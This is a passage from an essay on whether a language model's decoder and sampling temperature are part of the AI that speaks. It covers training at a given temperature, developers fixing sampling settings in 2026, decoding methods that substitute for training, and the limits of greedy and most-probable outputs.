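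The probabilities inside the network are better evidence of T than the text alone. In the lake example, "frozen" is about twelve times as likely at T = 2 as at T = 0.5. A system that compared its chosen words with the probabilities it had given them could add up such clues over a long reply and estimate T quite well. A reader with only the text would lack those probabilities. Song and colleagues did not test whether models can learn to make this comparison, though they cite evidence of privileged self-access in larger models after extra training.

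Song and colleagues don't discuss what the thermometer example implies about who speaks. A person who reads a thermometer learns about their fever the same way anyone else would, but the fever is still a state of their body. So a model's failure to detect its sampling temperature doesn't show that the decoder is outside the system. Comșa and Shanahan's case doesn't show that the decoder is inside it either, because they use "internal" broadly for processes hidden from the user. Someone who regards the decoder as external equipment could describe the same case as a model inferring how its equipment works.

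### Changing the setting without changing the speaker

Critics can object that the view produces too many speakers. If the speaker is the weights plus a decoder at T = 0.7, an operator who changes the temperature to 0.71 has replaced that speaker with another. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) describes an experimental system in which a small addition to the network can reset the temperature at each token, so a single sentence could have a dozen speakers.

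The objection works against anyone who identifies the speaker with a policy, because any change of temperature gives a new policy. But reinforcement learning doesn't require identifying an agent with its policy. Each training update changes the policy, yet researchers still describe one agent that improves over thousands of updates, which treats the policy as something the agent has and can replace.

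A defender of this view can therefore count a decoder as part of the speaker without counting any particular value of T. A guitar needs strings to make music, and the strings are part of the guitar, but it is still the same guitar after a player tunes or replaces them. A defender who replies this way concedes that the weights do most to determine which AI is speaking, but can still hold that nothing speaks until the weights have a decoder.

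Comșa and Shanahan face a related problem about continuity. Any model can take over a transcript that another model began and continue as if it had written the earlier replies, so a report about an earlier turn may not come from the entity that produced that turn. They therefore keep each test within a single reply, which they treat as the work of one entity, the conversational agent. This leaves open whether the next reply comes from the same entity, even if nobody changes the temperature.

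The guitar reply has a limit, because some decoders destroy the contribution of the weights. At a high enough T, the output is noise whichever model supplied the logits. A decoder that always takes the third most probable token is a less clear case, because its choices still depend on the weights. It is hard to say whether a system with that decoder is the old speaker behaving very badly or a new speaker, and the view sets no exact point where one becomes the other. Ordinary temperature changes fall far short of any such point. An operator who raises T from 1 to 2 makes the same speaker less reliable about the lake, much as keeping a witness awake all night makes their testimony less reliable.

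## The view that the setting belongs to the developer

On this view, every model has its own correct decoding settings, and the developer determines them. The developer trains the model at a certain temperature, tests it at or near that temperature, and releases the temperature value with the weights. Similarly, anyone with a turntable can play a 33 rpm album at 45 rpm, but 33 is still the right speed because the engineers cut the record at that speed.

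Several large developers put something like this view into practice in 2026, when they stopped letting operators choose the sampling settings on their newest models. The way developers train these models gives the view some support.

### Why training favours a particular temperature

A developer first trains a model to predict text using the plain softmax, which is the formula at T = 1. Reinforcement learning comes later and depends more directly on the temperature. For each task, the model writes several replies, called rollouts, at a chosen temperature. A program or another model scores each reply, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the scores determine which tokens become more probable.

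A token can affect the scores only if the decoder draws it. In the simplest version of the method, the average push on a token's logit is

(1/T) × p(i) × (average score when the decoder draws token i − average score overall)

where p(i) is the token's probability at temperature T. Suppose that the lake isn't frozen, and that a rollout scores 0 if it calls the lake frozen and 1 otherwise. At T = 1, the push on "frozen" is 0.09 × (0 − 0.91), or about −0.08. At T = 0.5, the decoder draws "frozen" less than 2% of the time, and the push is only −0.03. Training at the lower temperature corrects the mistake more slowly because the mistake rarely comes up.

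The temperature also affects which logits the model ends up with. Imagine two developers who each train a model until it picks the right word 90% of the time and a wrong word 10% of the time. One trains at T = 1 and needs a gap of 2.2 between the two logits. The other trains at T = 0.5 and needs a gap of only 1.1, since dividing by 0.5 doubles it. Operators who then change the temperature get different results from the two models:

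| | Right word at T = 0.5 | Right word at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained at T = 1 | 99% | 90% |
| Model trained at T = 0.5 | 90% | 75% |

A temperature of 1 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for every model. A person who places the decoder outside the AI might measure an operator's contribution from a baseline. That baseline could come from training, in which case it would be 1 for one of these models and 0.5 for the other.

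Cut-offs have a similar effect. If the developer uses top-p when sampling rollouts, the decoder never picks the tokens below the cut-off, so they never receive a score of their own. An operator who later removes the cut-off makes those tokens available again.

The difference grows over a long reply. If a bad token's logit is 7 below the best token's, the decoder picks the bad token about once in 1,100 steps at T = 1, so a reply of 1,000 tokens contains about one. At T = 2, a reply of that length contains about 29, and the model soon has to continue a kind of text it was never scored on in training.

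Low temperatures avoid stray tokens but can also produce unusual text. If the top token has a probability of 90% at every step, a typical rollout of 1,000 tokens at T = 1 includes about 100 less probable tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the top token, so its text is unusual in having no less probable tokens at all. One known risk is that the model starts to loop.

### Is the training temperature the best one?

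The argument so far gives a reason to stay fairly close to the training temperature, but it doesn't show that the training temperature is the best one for use. In the table above, the model trained at T = 1 picks the right word more often at T = 0.5 than at T = 1. Developers need variety during training because the model can't learn that an answer works unless it sometimes tries it. An operator who wants one reliable answer may not need that variety.

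The best setting also depends on what the operator does with the replies. Suppose a model is given two maths problems. At a low temperature, it always solves problem A and never solves problem B. At a higher temperature, it solves A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. With one attempt at each problem, both settings average 50%. If the operator can check answers and allows ten attempts at each, the low temperature still solves only A, but the higher one solves A almost every time and B 65% of the time. A developer who doesn't know how many attempts an operator will allow can't know which setting is better.

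A comparison of temperatures therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance. It should also repeat each question many times, since one lucky answer can decide a short test. Scores from single attempts could favour the developer's temperature even if another works better for an operator who can check several answers.

The developer's testing is a better reason to keep its settings than the training argument. When a developer reports that a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts, that rate is for the settings used in the test. An operator who doubles the temperature is using a setting that the developer may never have tested. But this supports a warning as much as a ban, because the operator could repeat the tests at the new setting.

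### How the rules changed

OpenAI restricted the settings early, on models that reason at length before they answer. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users listed the company's models from o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and reported that the reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings. GPT-5.2 is an exception because it accepts temperature and top-p if the operator sets its reasoning effort to "none". The list is unofficial, and the user who started the thread had looked for an official table without finding one.

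Anthropic moved more gradually. Its *Release Notes* (2025) and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) cover most of the steps. The rule for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 comes from Anthropic's guide for operators on updating their software.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 24, 2025 | The default temperature for new prompts in Anthropic's web console rises from 0 to 1, to match the programming interface |
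| May 22, 2025 | The default top-p falls from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models |
| August 5, 2025 | Opus 4.1 accepts a temperature or a top-p value, but not both |
| By October 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have the same restriction |
| April 16, 2026 | Opus 4.7 launches and rejects any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default |
| May 28, 2026 | Opus 4.8 launches with the same rule |
| June 30, 2026 | Sonnet 5 launches with the same rule |
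| August 20, 2026 | Anthropic removes the three settings from its Python library's functions for sending messages |
| October 7, 2026 | Haiku 5.5 launches, and using the settings can cause an error |

Anthropic again tells operators to leave the settings out in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, written for models launched in November 2026. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the permitted values for the previous Fable model, which Amazon's cloud service also offers. Temperature must be 1.0 or absent, and top-p must be 0.99 or absent. An operator can't send both, and top-k isn't available.

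The fixed setting is therefore close to plain sampling at T = 1, but it removes some improbable tokens. In the lake example it removes nothing, because "cold" and "deep" together have only 91% of the probability, so "frozen" keeps its 9%.

The small change in top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 can matter over a whole reply. Suppose sensible tokens have 99.8% of the probability at every step and nonsensical tokens have the rest. A top-p of 0.99 removes all the nonsense, while 0.999 keeps about half of it, enough to put at least one nonsensical token in about four in ten 500-token replies.

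Operators noticed the 2026 change when their products stopped working. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that Opus 4.7, accessed through Amazon's Bedrock service, returned the error "temperature is deprecated for this model."

Google had advised operators to keep Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0. In July 2026 it went further with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which it says ignore temperature, top-p and top-k. Google also says that future generations will return an error if a request includes these settings.

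The Chinese developer DeepSeek lets operators change the decoding settings in only one of its models' two modes. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a model in thinking mode, which writes out its reasoning before answering, accepts temperature and top-p settings but ignores them. Thinking mode is on by default. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, fixes the values for its Kimi models in both modes, with different values for each.

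A setting that the service silently ignores can mislead people more than one that causes an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, ignores the three settings for Opus 4.7. An operator, or a researcher comparing models, could send a temperature of 0 through such a service, receive a normal reply, and report results "at temperature 0" that came from ordinary sampling.

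Some developers have kept the settings. Mistral still describes temperature as a setting to adjust by task, with low values for mathematics and classification and high ones for brainstorming. Cohere offers both temperature and a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeatable. Its example uses a model from May 2026. Cohere warns that later updates to a model may stop a seed from reproducing the same text.

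### Recommended settings for open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's weights can recommend a temperature in the model card, the document that describes the model. It can also include a configuration file with default values. Serving software often reads this file automatically, so an operator who changes nothing gets the developer's settings. An operator who disagrees can edit the file or send a different value with each request.

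The software can also offer choices that the developer never mentioned. Modular's *SamplingParams* lists the settings in the company's serving software, which include temperature, top-p and top-k for each request, and a separate "thinking temperature". An operator could therefore let a model reason at T = 1 and write its final answer at T = 0.3. If the developer trained the model at a single temperature, training never used this combination.

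Operators of these models are free to change the setting, so the view can only mean that the developer's recommended value is the standard and other values are modifications.

### Reasons the developers gave

Anthropic did give a reason for the smaller change in May 2025, when it lowered the default top-p "to increase answer quality and decrease tool errors" (mistakes when a model calls other software). The entry includes no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

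The reasons for the removal in 2026 are less clear. Anthropic's release notes give none in the entries for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5. The blog AI Beat (2026) reports secondhand that Anthropic considered the settings a poor way to control output and thought prompting was more reliable. Another secondary source, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), reports Anthropic as stating that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. Operators who used it for that purpose therefore lost less than they might think, but this doesn't explain the removal.

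Google also gives no reason in its guide to the new models. DeepSeek explains only that it ignores the settings, instead of rejecting them, to keep older software working.

The link between training and temperature could explain all these changes. OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict the settings mainly when a model reasons at length, which would fit, since developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train that ability. But this is an inference, because none of the companies gives that reason in these documents.

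Watermarking is another possible motive for removing the settings. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise a model's output, and some methods create it by influencing the sampler's random choices. In November 2026 Anthropic added its watermark to text from Sonnet 4.6, an older model that still accepts the settings, and warned that text from requests with non-default values might lack it. Anthropic added the watermark to Opus 4.7 the same day without that exception. Fixed settings may make watermarking simpler, but Anthropic doesn't connect the two decisions, and it removed the settings more than six months before it added the watermark. Lower support costs are an equally plausible guess.

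### What operators still control

The main replacement is an effort setting, which determines how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic calls effort the "primary control" for Opus 5 and offers five levels, from low to max. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a model that always reasons first, with effort controlling the depth, delay and cost. Google has a similar setting called the thinking level.

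Temperature changes how the decoder chooses each token, while effort mostly changes how much text the model writes before its answer. An operator who used to raise the temperature to get ten different advertising slogans can't expect the same result from raising the effort. Asking for ten different slogans in one request would work better.

The developer also decides what an effort level means, so the same level, like the same temperature, can produce different behaviour in different models. Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. The default level is medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2. In mid-2026 DeepSeek treated requests for low effort on V4 Pro as requests for high effort, although it planned to revise this in August.

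Operators can still write instructions, and Google recommends explicit rules for those who want more predictable output. Instructions change the probabilities before the decoder uses them. In the lake example at T = 1, two draws produce the same word 51% of the time. If an instruction raises the probability of "cold" from 67% to 97%, the draws match about 94% of the time, whereas greedy decoding would give "cold" every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs.

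Some instructions have also become less effective. Operators could usually stop Fable 5.1 from reasoning by telling it to answer directly. In its own tests, Anthropic found that this instruction didn't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above, and it tells operators to lower the effort level instead.

Operators can also require a format, such as a form with named fields, and the service makes the output follow it, though Fable 5.2 doesn't offer this to organisations that manage their own encryption keys. Anthropic has removed some other ways to steer a reply, including writing its opening words and forcing the model to use a particular tool.

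### Does fixing a setting make it part of the AI?

Developers fix many things that nobody would count as part of an AI. Anthropic sets Fable 5.2's price at $8 per million input tokens and limits its replies to 128,000 tokens, and operators can't change either. So even though operators can no longer change the temperature on many hosted models, that isn't enough to show that it has become as much a part of the AI as the weights, as a supporter of the view might argue.

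The supporter can answer that the temperature, unlike a price, affects which words come out. But it also affected them when operators controlled it. If that influence makes the decoder part of the AI, the decoder was already part of it before 2026, and the developer's decision to fix the setting did not make it so.

The claim that a developer makes temperature part of the AI by fixing it is harder to defend when the same model runs in more than one place. DeepSeek releases model weights for download and also runs models on its own service. Someone who runs a downloaded model can choose any temperature, but a customer who uses the same weights through the service in thinking mode can't. If the claim were true, the same weights would belong to two AIs at once, one that includes a temperature and one that doesn't. The result would be odder still for GPT-5.2, whose temperature would become part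 of the AI whenever an operator turned reasoning on.

On one day in May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p from 0.999 for all its models, including some it had finished training long before. Either 0.999 was never the right value for those older models, or the right value can change after training. Both possibilities weaken the claim that training fixes one correct setting for each model, though training may still make some settings better than others.

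The comparison with a record suggests a more modest version of the view. The correct speed is a fact about the record, but the motor that turns it is part of the turntable. Similarly, a suitable temperature could be a fact about the weights even if the decoder is separate equipment. This version concerns only which value is suitable, so it is compatible with the decoder being inside or outside the AI.

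This view helps to assign responsibility. Suppose a hosted chatbot calls the lake frozen, and its developer allows only T = 1. The operator can't have raised the temperature, so the 9% chance of "frozen" comes from the weights, the instructions and a setting that the developer chose. With an open-weight model, investigators would first have to find out which temperature the operator used.

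## Whether a line between model and decoder can be drawn

People who place the decoder inside the AI and those who place it outside both assume a definite boundary between model and decoder. Temperature is a problem for this assumption because anyone with the weights can build the temperature into them without changing the system's behaviour.

### Moving the temperature into the weights

A token's logit is h · u(i), where h is the model's summary of the text so far and u(i) is the token's own list of numbers in the last layer, plus a constant b(i) in some models. Dividing by the temperature gives

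z(i)/T = (h · u(i) + b(i))/T = h · (u(i)/T) + b(i)/T

The right-hand side is the logit of a second model, identical to the original except that every number in its last layer is 1/T times as large. A model at T = 0.5 and a copy with a doubled last layer at T = 1 are therefore the same function. In the lake example, the copy's logits are 4, 2 and 0, and the plain softmax turns them into 87%, 12% and 2%, just as the original does at T = 0.5. (Some models use the same lists to read tokens as to score them. An engineer would have to make a separate copy for scoring, so that the doubling didn't affect the input.)

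Aboulalaâ notes that different weights can define the same probabilities, for example when a change of scale in one part of the network compensates for a change in another. The same can happen between the model and the decoder, since doubling the last layer's weights and doubling the temperature leaves the probabilities unchanged.

This is a problem for anyone who measures an operator's contribution as the distance from sampling at T = 1. An operator can raise "cold" from 67% to 87% either by lowering the temperature to 0.5 or by doubling the last layer and leaving T at 1, but only the first change counts as a contribution under this measure. Measuring from the developer's released weights would fix this, but the result would then depend on the weight file's history as well as on what the system does.

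The model and the decoder could still be separate things, even though temperature depends on both. Similarly, a recording and an amplifier are separate objects, but the volume in the room depends on both. A sound engineer can make the recording louder, or a listener can turn up the amplifier, and the music sounds the same.

Top-p can't move into the weights in this way. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, while top-p sets some probabilities to exactly zero. An infinitely negative constant in the last layer would ban a token after every text, as an operator's token ban does, but the tokens top-p removes depend on the text. It might drop "frozen" after "The lake is" and keep it after "The pipes have". In the optimisation account of Ji and colleagues, a cut-off limits which tokens the decoder may consider, while temperature sets how much weight the decoder gives to spreading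 probability across tokens.

If the model included everything that an engineer could rewrite as weights, it would include temperature but not top-p. That boundary would be strange, since the same software applies both settings and an operator could send them in the same request.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening sentences

At T = 0.5, the decoder in effect squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which shifts probability toward likely tokens. If it squared the probabilities of whole sentences instead, the outcome would be different.

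In the two-step tree used earlier to explain greedy decoding, sentences start with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Squaring these two probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.16, which raises A's share to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole sentences instead lowers A's share. A leads to four sentences with a probability of 0.15 each, and their squares add up to 0.09. B leads to two sentences with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.04, and their squares add up to 0.131. A's share is then 0.09 out of 0.221, or 41%.

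| | Starts with A | Starts with B | Most probable sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharpening | 60% | 40% | 36% |
| Each token at T = 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 30% |
| Whole sentences squared | 41% | 59% | 59% |

Low temperature favours A because the sentences it leads to are likely as a group, although none of them is very likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole sentences favours B because it leads to one very likely sentence. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that the two kinds of sharpening differ in general and calls the belief that they are equivalent a common misconception.

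Rescaling the last layer can't produce the 41%, because the right probability for the first word depends on sentences that the model hasn't written yet. A differently trained network could produce it. If that network assigned A a probability of 41% at the first step and had the matching probabilities at the second, ordinary sampling at T = 1 would generate the same sentences in the same proportions. In principle, then, the same behaviour could come from the developer's training or the operator's decoding.

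### Decoding in place of training

Karan and Du tested how far decoding can replace training. They sharpened the probabilities of whole texts by raising them to the power 4. Calculating the result exactly would mean adding up every possible text, so they approximated it with a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings:

- the model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature;
- the program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it;
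- the program keeps either the old version or the new one by a partly random rule that favours the text the model finds more probable;
- after ten of these rewrites, the model starts the next block.

The procedure never changes the weights or checks whether an answer is correct. Karan and Du compared the results with versions of the same models trained on mathematics problems using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The tests were MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (science questions). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt.

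| Model and test | No sharpening | Low temperature | Whole texts sharpened | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
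| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, science | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, sharpening came within four points of reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the training hadn't covered. Sharpening's large lead in programming with Phi-3.5-mini is less impressive, because reinforcement learning made that model worse. Low temperature alone produced about three quarters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain in mathematics, and an engineer could have achieved that part by scaling up the weights of the last layer.

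Karan and Du estimate that the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a way to sample from the same sharpened probabilities 7 to 40 times faster, with similar accuracy.

A later test with newer models was less favourable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.2-3B. On MATH-500, sharpening whole texts added only 2 to 4 points to ordinary sampling and stayed about 10 points behind reinforcement learning. The gain was small partly because the ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, sharpening brought no consistent gain. On the 2024 problems, the smaller Qwen model scored 9.6% with sharpening, 10.0% without it and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. Sharpening also raised the share of AIME answers that ended without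 a final result from 12% to 22%.

Zhang and colleagues then let the untrained model write most of each answer, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% on its own.

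The 4% of tokens that were borrowed come from the trained model's weights, so someone still has to do the training. A decoder might get some of the gain without training, since *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds that sharpening whole texts changes the probabilities mainly at a small number of uncertain points. But when Zhang and colleagues used the untrained model's own top choices at the points of disagreement, they recovered only about half of the gain, including the part due to "Alright".

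Decoding can therefore replace some training, but apparently less of it on hard problems. When it does, it is unclear whether a test measures the model's ability or the decoder's. Karan and Du's sampler has no mathematical knowledge built in and uses only the probabilities that the weights supply, so a person who identifies the AI with its weights can say that the weights already had the ability. But this view needs a limit on how much work a decoder may do, because a decoder with enough time and a way to check answers could try every possible text and "reveal" the ability to solve almost anything. A claim about what a model can do should therefore specify the decoder, or at least how much computation it uses.

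### Models that set their own temperature

Some researchers have made the choice of temperature part of the network's own calculation. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) traces learned temperatures back to 2020. In the influential *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024), Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues added a small network to Llama 3 8B. This network takes the model's summary of the text as input and selects a temperature from a short list, either once per reply or at every token.

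Nobody knows the correct temperature for a given token, so Dhuliawala and colleagues trained the addition on preferences. The system wrote several replies to a prompt at different temperatures, a program scored them, and training made the temperatures used for the best reply more likely and those used for the worst less likely. Llama's own weights didn't change. The addition learned to choose low temperatures for arithmetic and high ones for stories. For a story in which every sentence had to begin with "Ab", the temperatures it chose averaged 0.21 for the first token of each sentence and 0.55 for the rest.

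Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, went further with AutoDeco, which predicts a temperature and a top-p value for every token. They trained it by comparing its probabilities with the tokens of correct solutions. A sharp top-p cut-off hinders this training, because a small change in p usually has no effect but occasionally removes a token entirely. During training, they therefore replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual reduction in the probabilities of tokens beyond it.

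The researchers added AutoDeco to four models and tested each on four sets of mathematics problems. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 30.6% with greedy decoding, 34.8% with sampling at T = 1 and 37.4% with AutoDeco. The gain was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which rose from 56.6% with the better of the two simple methods to 58.1% with AutoDeco. AutoDeco took only 1–2% more time. It came within one percentage point of the best fixed settings, which the researchers had found by searching on the test questions themselves.

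AutoDeco can also respond to instructions about randomness, though not reliably without extra training. After that training, a request for low diversity reduced the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, and the temperature fell for 99 of 100 questions. A request for no randomness should have brought the temperature close to zero, but it lowered it only modestly.

The decoder is arguably still separate from such a model, even though the temperature now comes from trained weights and depends on what the model has read. An operator could remove AutoDeco entirely and get the original model back, because its weights never changed. We could treat the logits after division as the model's real logits, which leaves the decoder only to draw a token at T = 1 (after the top-p cut-off), but the operator could still divide those logits by another temperature.

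A decoder is harder to remove cleanly from a model when the two train together. *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, the experimental system mentioned earlier, uses the same rewards to train its choices of token and temperature. It reports an average of 40.9% on mathematics tests for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, against 39.6% for the best fixed training temperature. If an operator removed the part that sets the temperature, the remaining weights would still have been trained to work with it.

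Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, built something similar to AutoDeco but describe it as an adapter that acts on a fixed model. Their token-level version chooses a temperature at each step using the model's internal state and the number of tokens left in the operator's budget. The developer can't know that number during training, and a good temperature can depend on it, so even a learned decoder may need information from the operator.

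The way AutoDeco was trained also complicates the claim that the model is in control. A team led by Tencent trained the additions for models that Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI had released. An operator could do the same, and the resulting temperature would reflect the operator's choice of training examples.

### Is T = 1 the native setting?

If a model had a natural temperature, we could treat that value as part of the model and every other value as interference. T = 1 is the obvious candidate.

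The case for drawing a line is strong for a model that has only learned to predict text, because only sampling at T = 1 without cut-offs reproduces the probabilities that training fitted to real text. The value 1 is a convention. If engineers divided the logits by 2 during training, there would still be exactly one matching temperature, but it would be 2.

Reinforcement learning weakens the case for a native temperature because it doesn't aim to reproduce the frequencies of real text. A model gets the best average score by always giving the correct answer, so one that gives it 90% of the time may do so only because training stopped there. Some training methods also penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. The best compromise between score and penalty can then spread probability over several answers, and it occurs at the temperature used in training. This restores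 some of the case, but the native temperature doesn't have to be 1. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* compares training at temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, which gave the 4-billion-parameter model average scores of 37.6%, 38.5% and 39.6%.

"Native" could also mean the temperature at which a model performs best, but this differs between tasks. Wang and colleagues searched for the best fixed settings for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron-8B and chose a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9 for one set of mathematics problems, and a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.6 for science questions.

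After reinforcement learning, the best reason to treat T = 1 as special is that the developer trained the model at that temperature, if it did. That is a good reason to use T = 1 as a reference point, but a reply sampled at T = 0.8 is no less the AI's own.

### Letting the purpose decide

A pluralist would draw the boundary in different places depending on what someone wants to explain or attribute. We would look at a chatbot's weights to explain why it knows the capital of France, but at the decoder to explain how Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 49.6% to 74.8% without any training. *The Artificial Self* takes a similar approach, allowing several coherent boundaries for an AI.

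Dhuliawala and colleagues provide a practical example. In one of their training formulas, the added network outputs a temperature, and they treat the part that writes the words as an "external mechanism". In another, they treat the added network as an "internal mechanism" of a model that outputs only words. To get the probability of a word, this second formula averages over the possible temperatures:

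P(word) = Σ P(word | temperature) × P(temperature)

The two formulas describe the same equipment and led to the same accuracy, 81.59%, in a test on school mathematics problems. The researchers could choose whichever made training easier, and it would be odd to call either description false.

Pluralism works less well when people disagree about who said something. Suppose a user walks onto a lake because a chatbot called it frozen, then asks whether the AI really told them that. A pluralist has to ask why they want to know. An engineer trying to prevent the error should examine the weights and the settings, and a court would ask who chose them. But the user may only want to know whether the AI said it. The pluralist then has to decide which boundary matters for speaking, and that is the question the other views disagree about.

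A developer could also abuse a flexible boundary by including the decoder when advertising a test score and excluding it when the same system gives a false answer. A pluralist can forbid this by requiring the same boundary for praise and blame. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B gets credit for the 74.8% of problems it solved with Karan and Du's sampler, it also gets the blame for the 25.2% it got wrong. But assigning both credit and blame to the weights alone would also satisfy the rule, so the user can't use it to decide whether the AI called the lake frozen.

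## Whether greedy output is the model's considered answer

One argument for treating temperature 0 as special is that greedy decoding reveals what the model really answers, while sampling adds chance variation. If so, a user who wants to know whether the AI called the lake frozen could find out by asking again at temperature 0.

One can naturally argue that greedy output is the model's considered answer. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token at every step, so the reply seems to follow the model's own ranking. No random number affects the choice, so nobody can blame a wrong word on bad luck. The reply should also be the same each time, much as a person with a settled opinion repeats it whenever asked. In the lake example, greedy decoding always produces "cold", so a defender of this view can conclude that "cold" is the model's answer and that "frozen" only ever comes from the sampler.

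Researchers sometimes treat greedy output as representative of the model. Wang and colleagues mention in their survey that Google used greedy decoding in its report on Gemini.

### The top score and the most probable meaning

In the two-step tree, greedy decoding starts with A and misses the most probable sentence, which starts with B. But a user usually cares about what a reply means rather than its exact wording, and the most probable meaning can be one that neither sentence expresses.

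If A's four continuations are paraphrases, such as four ways of warning that the ice is thin, their shared meaning has a probability of 60%. If they are four different claims, such as four different depths for the lake, each has a probability of only 15%, and the likely sentence after B is more probable than any of them.

| | A's four sentences are paraphrases | A's four sentences are different claims |
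|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | A sentence starting with A | A sentence starting with A |
| Most probable sentence | The likely one after B (36%) | The likely one after B (36%) |
| Most probable meaning | The shared meaning after A (60%) | The likely one after B (36%) |

In the first case, a perfect search for the most probable sentence misses the most probable meaning. Greedy decoding finds it, but only because all four paraphrases happen to start with the same token.

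They often don't. Imagine that someone asks whether the lake is frozen, and the model gives "No" a probability of 35% as the first word, "Yes" 25%, "Certainly" 20% and "Indeed" 20%. If the last three all introduce the same answer, that answer has 65%, but greedy decoding says no. Lower temperatures move gradually towards the less probable answer:

| Temperature | Some form of yes | No |
|---|---|---|
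| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 68% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |

The greedy answer also depends on where in a sentence the uncertainty falls. A four-token sentence with a probability of 0.7 at every step has a total probability of 0.24, and greedy decoding is certain to produce it. Another sentence with 0.9 at three steps and 0.33 at the last has the same total, but greedy decoding misses it if another candidate for the last token has a probability of 0.4. More generally, Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, proves under some simplifying assumptions that, for a given total, greedy decoding is most likely to recover a text when the probability is spread evenly over its tokens. Yao studied a model that can fill in a passage's tokens in different orders, but the arithmetic above applies to ordinary models too.

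### When the most probable output is empty

A defender could give up greedy decoding and say that the model's real answer is the most probable complete text. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a way to find that text exactly for machine translation. Every added token lowers a text's probability, so the program could abandon a partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete one found so far. This let it skip most of the search and still guarantee finding the most probable translation.

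They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a model trained to translate into German. BLEU, in the table below, measures similarity to a human translation, and higher is better.

| Method | Missed the most probable translation | Returned nothing | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, with the end-of-sentence token coming first. With a stronger model, this happened for 25.8% of sentences.

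An empty output can be more probable than a good translation because a sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities at each step, and an empty output has only one step. If the end-of-sentence token has a probability of 0.1% at the start, the empty output is more probable than a 20-token translation with a probability of 70% at each step, since 0.7 to the power 20 is only 0.08%. Greedy decoding avoids the empty output because it picks the most probable first token, which here has a probability of 70%.

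This undermines the first part of the case for greedy output. If having the highest score made a text the model's real answer, this model's real answer to half the sentences would be an empty translation. Greedy decoding gave usable translations partly because it failed to find the highest-scoring text.

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model for these results. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad most probable output. Suppose there are 2^100 good ways to write the abstract of a scientific paper, all equally common, and one training example in a trillion is one of ten useless texts instead. Each useless text is then far more probable than any single good abstract. Exact search would return a useless text every time, even though a sampler would draw one only once in a trillion tries.

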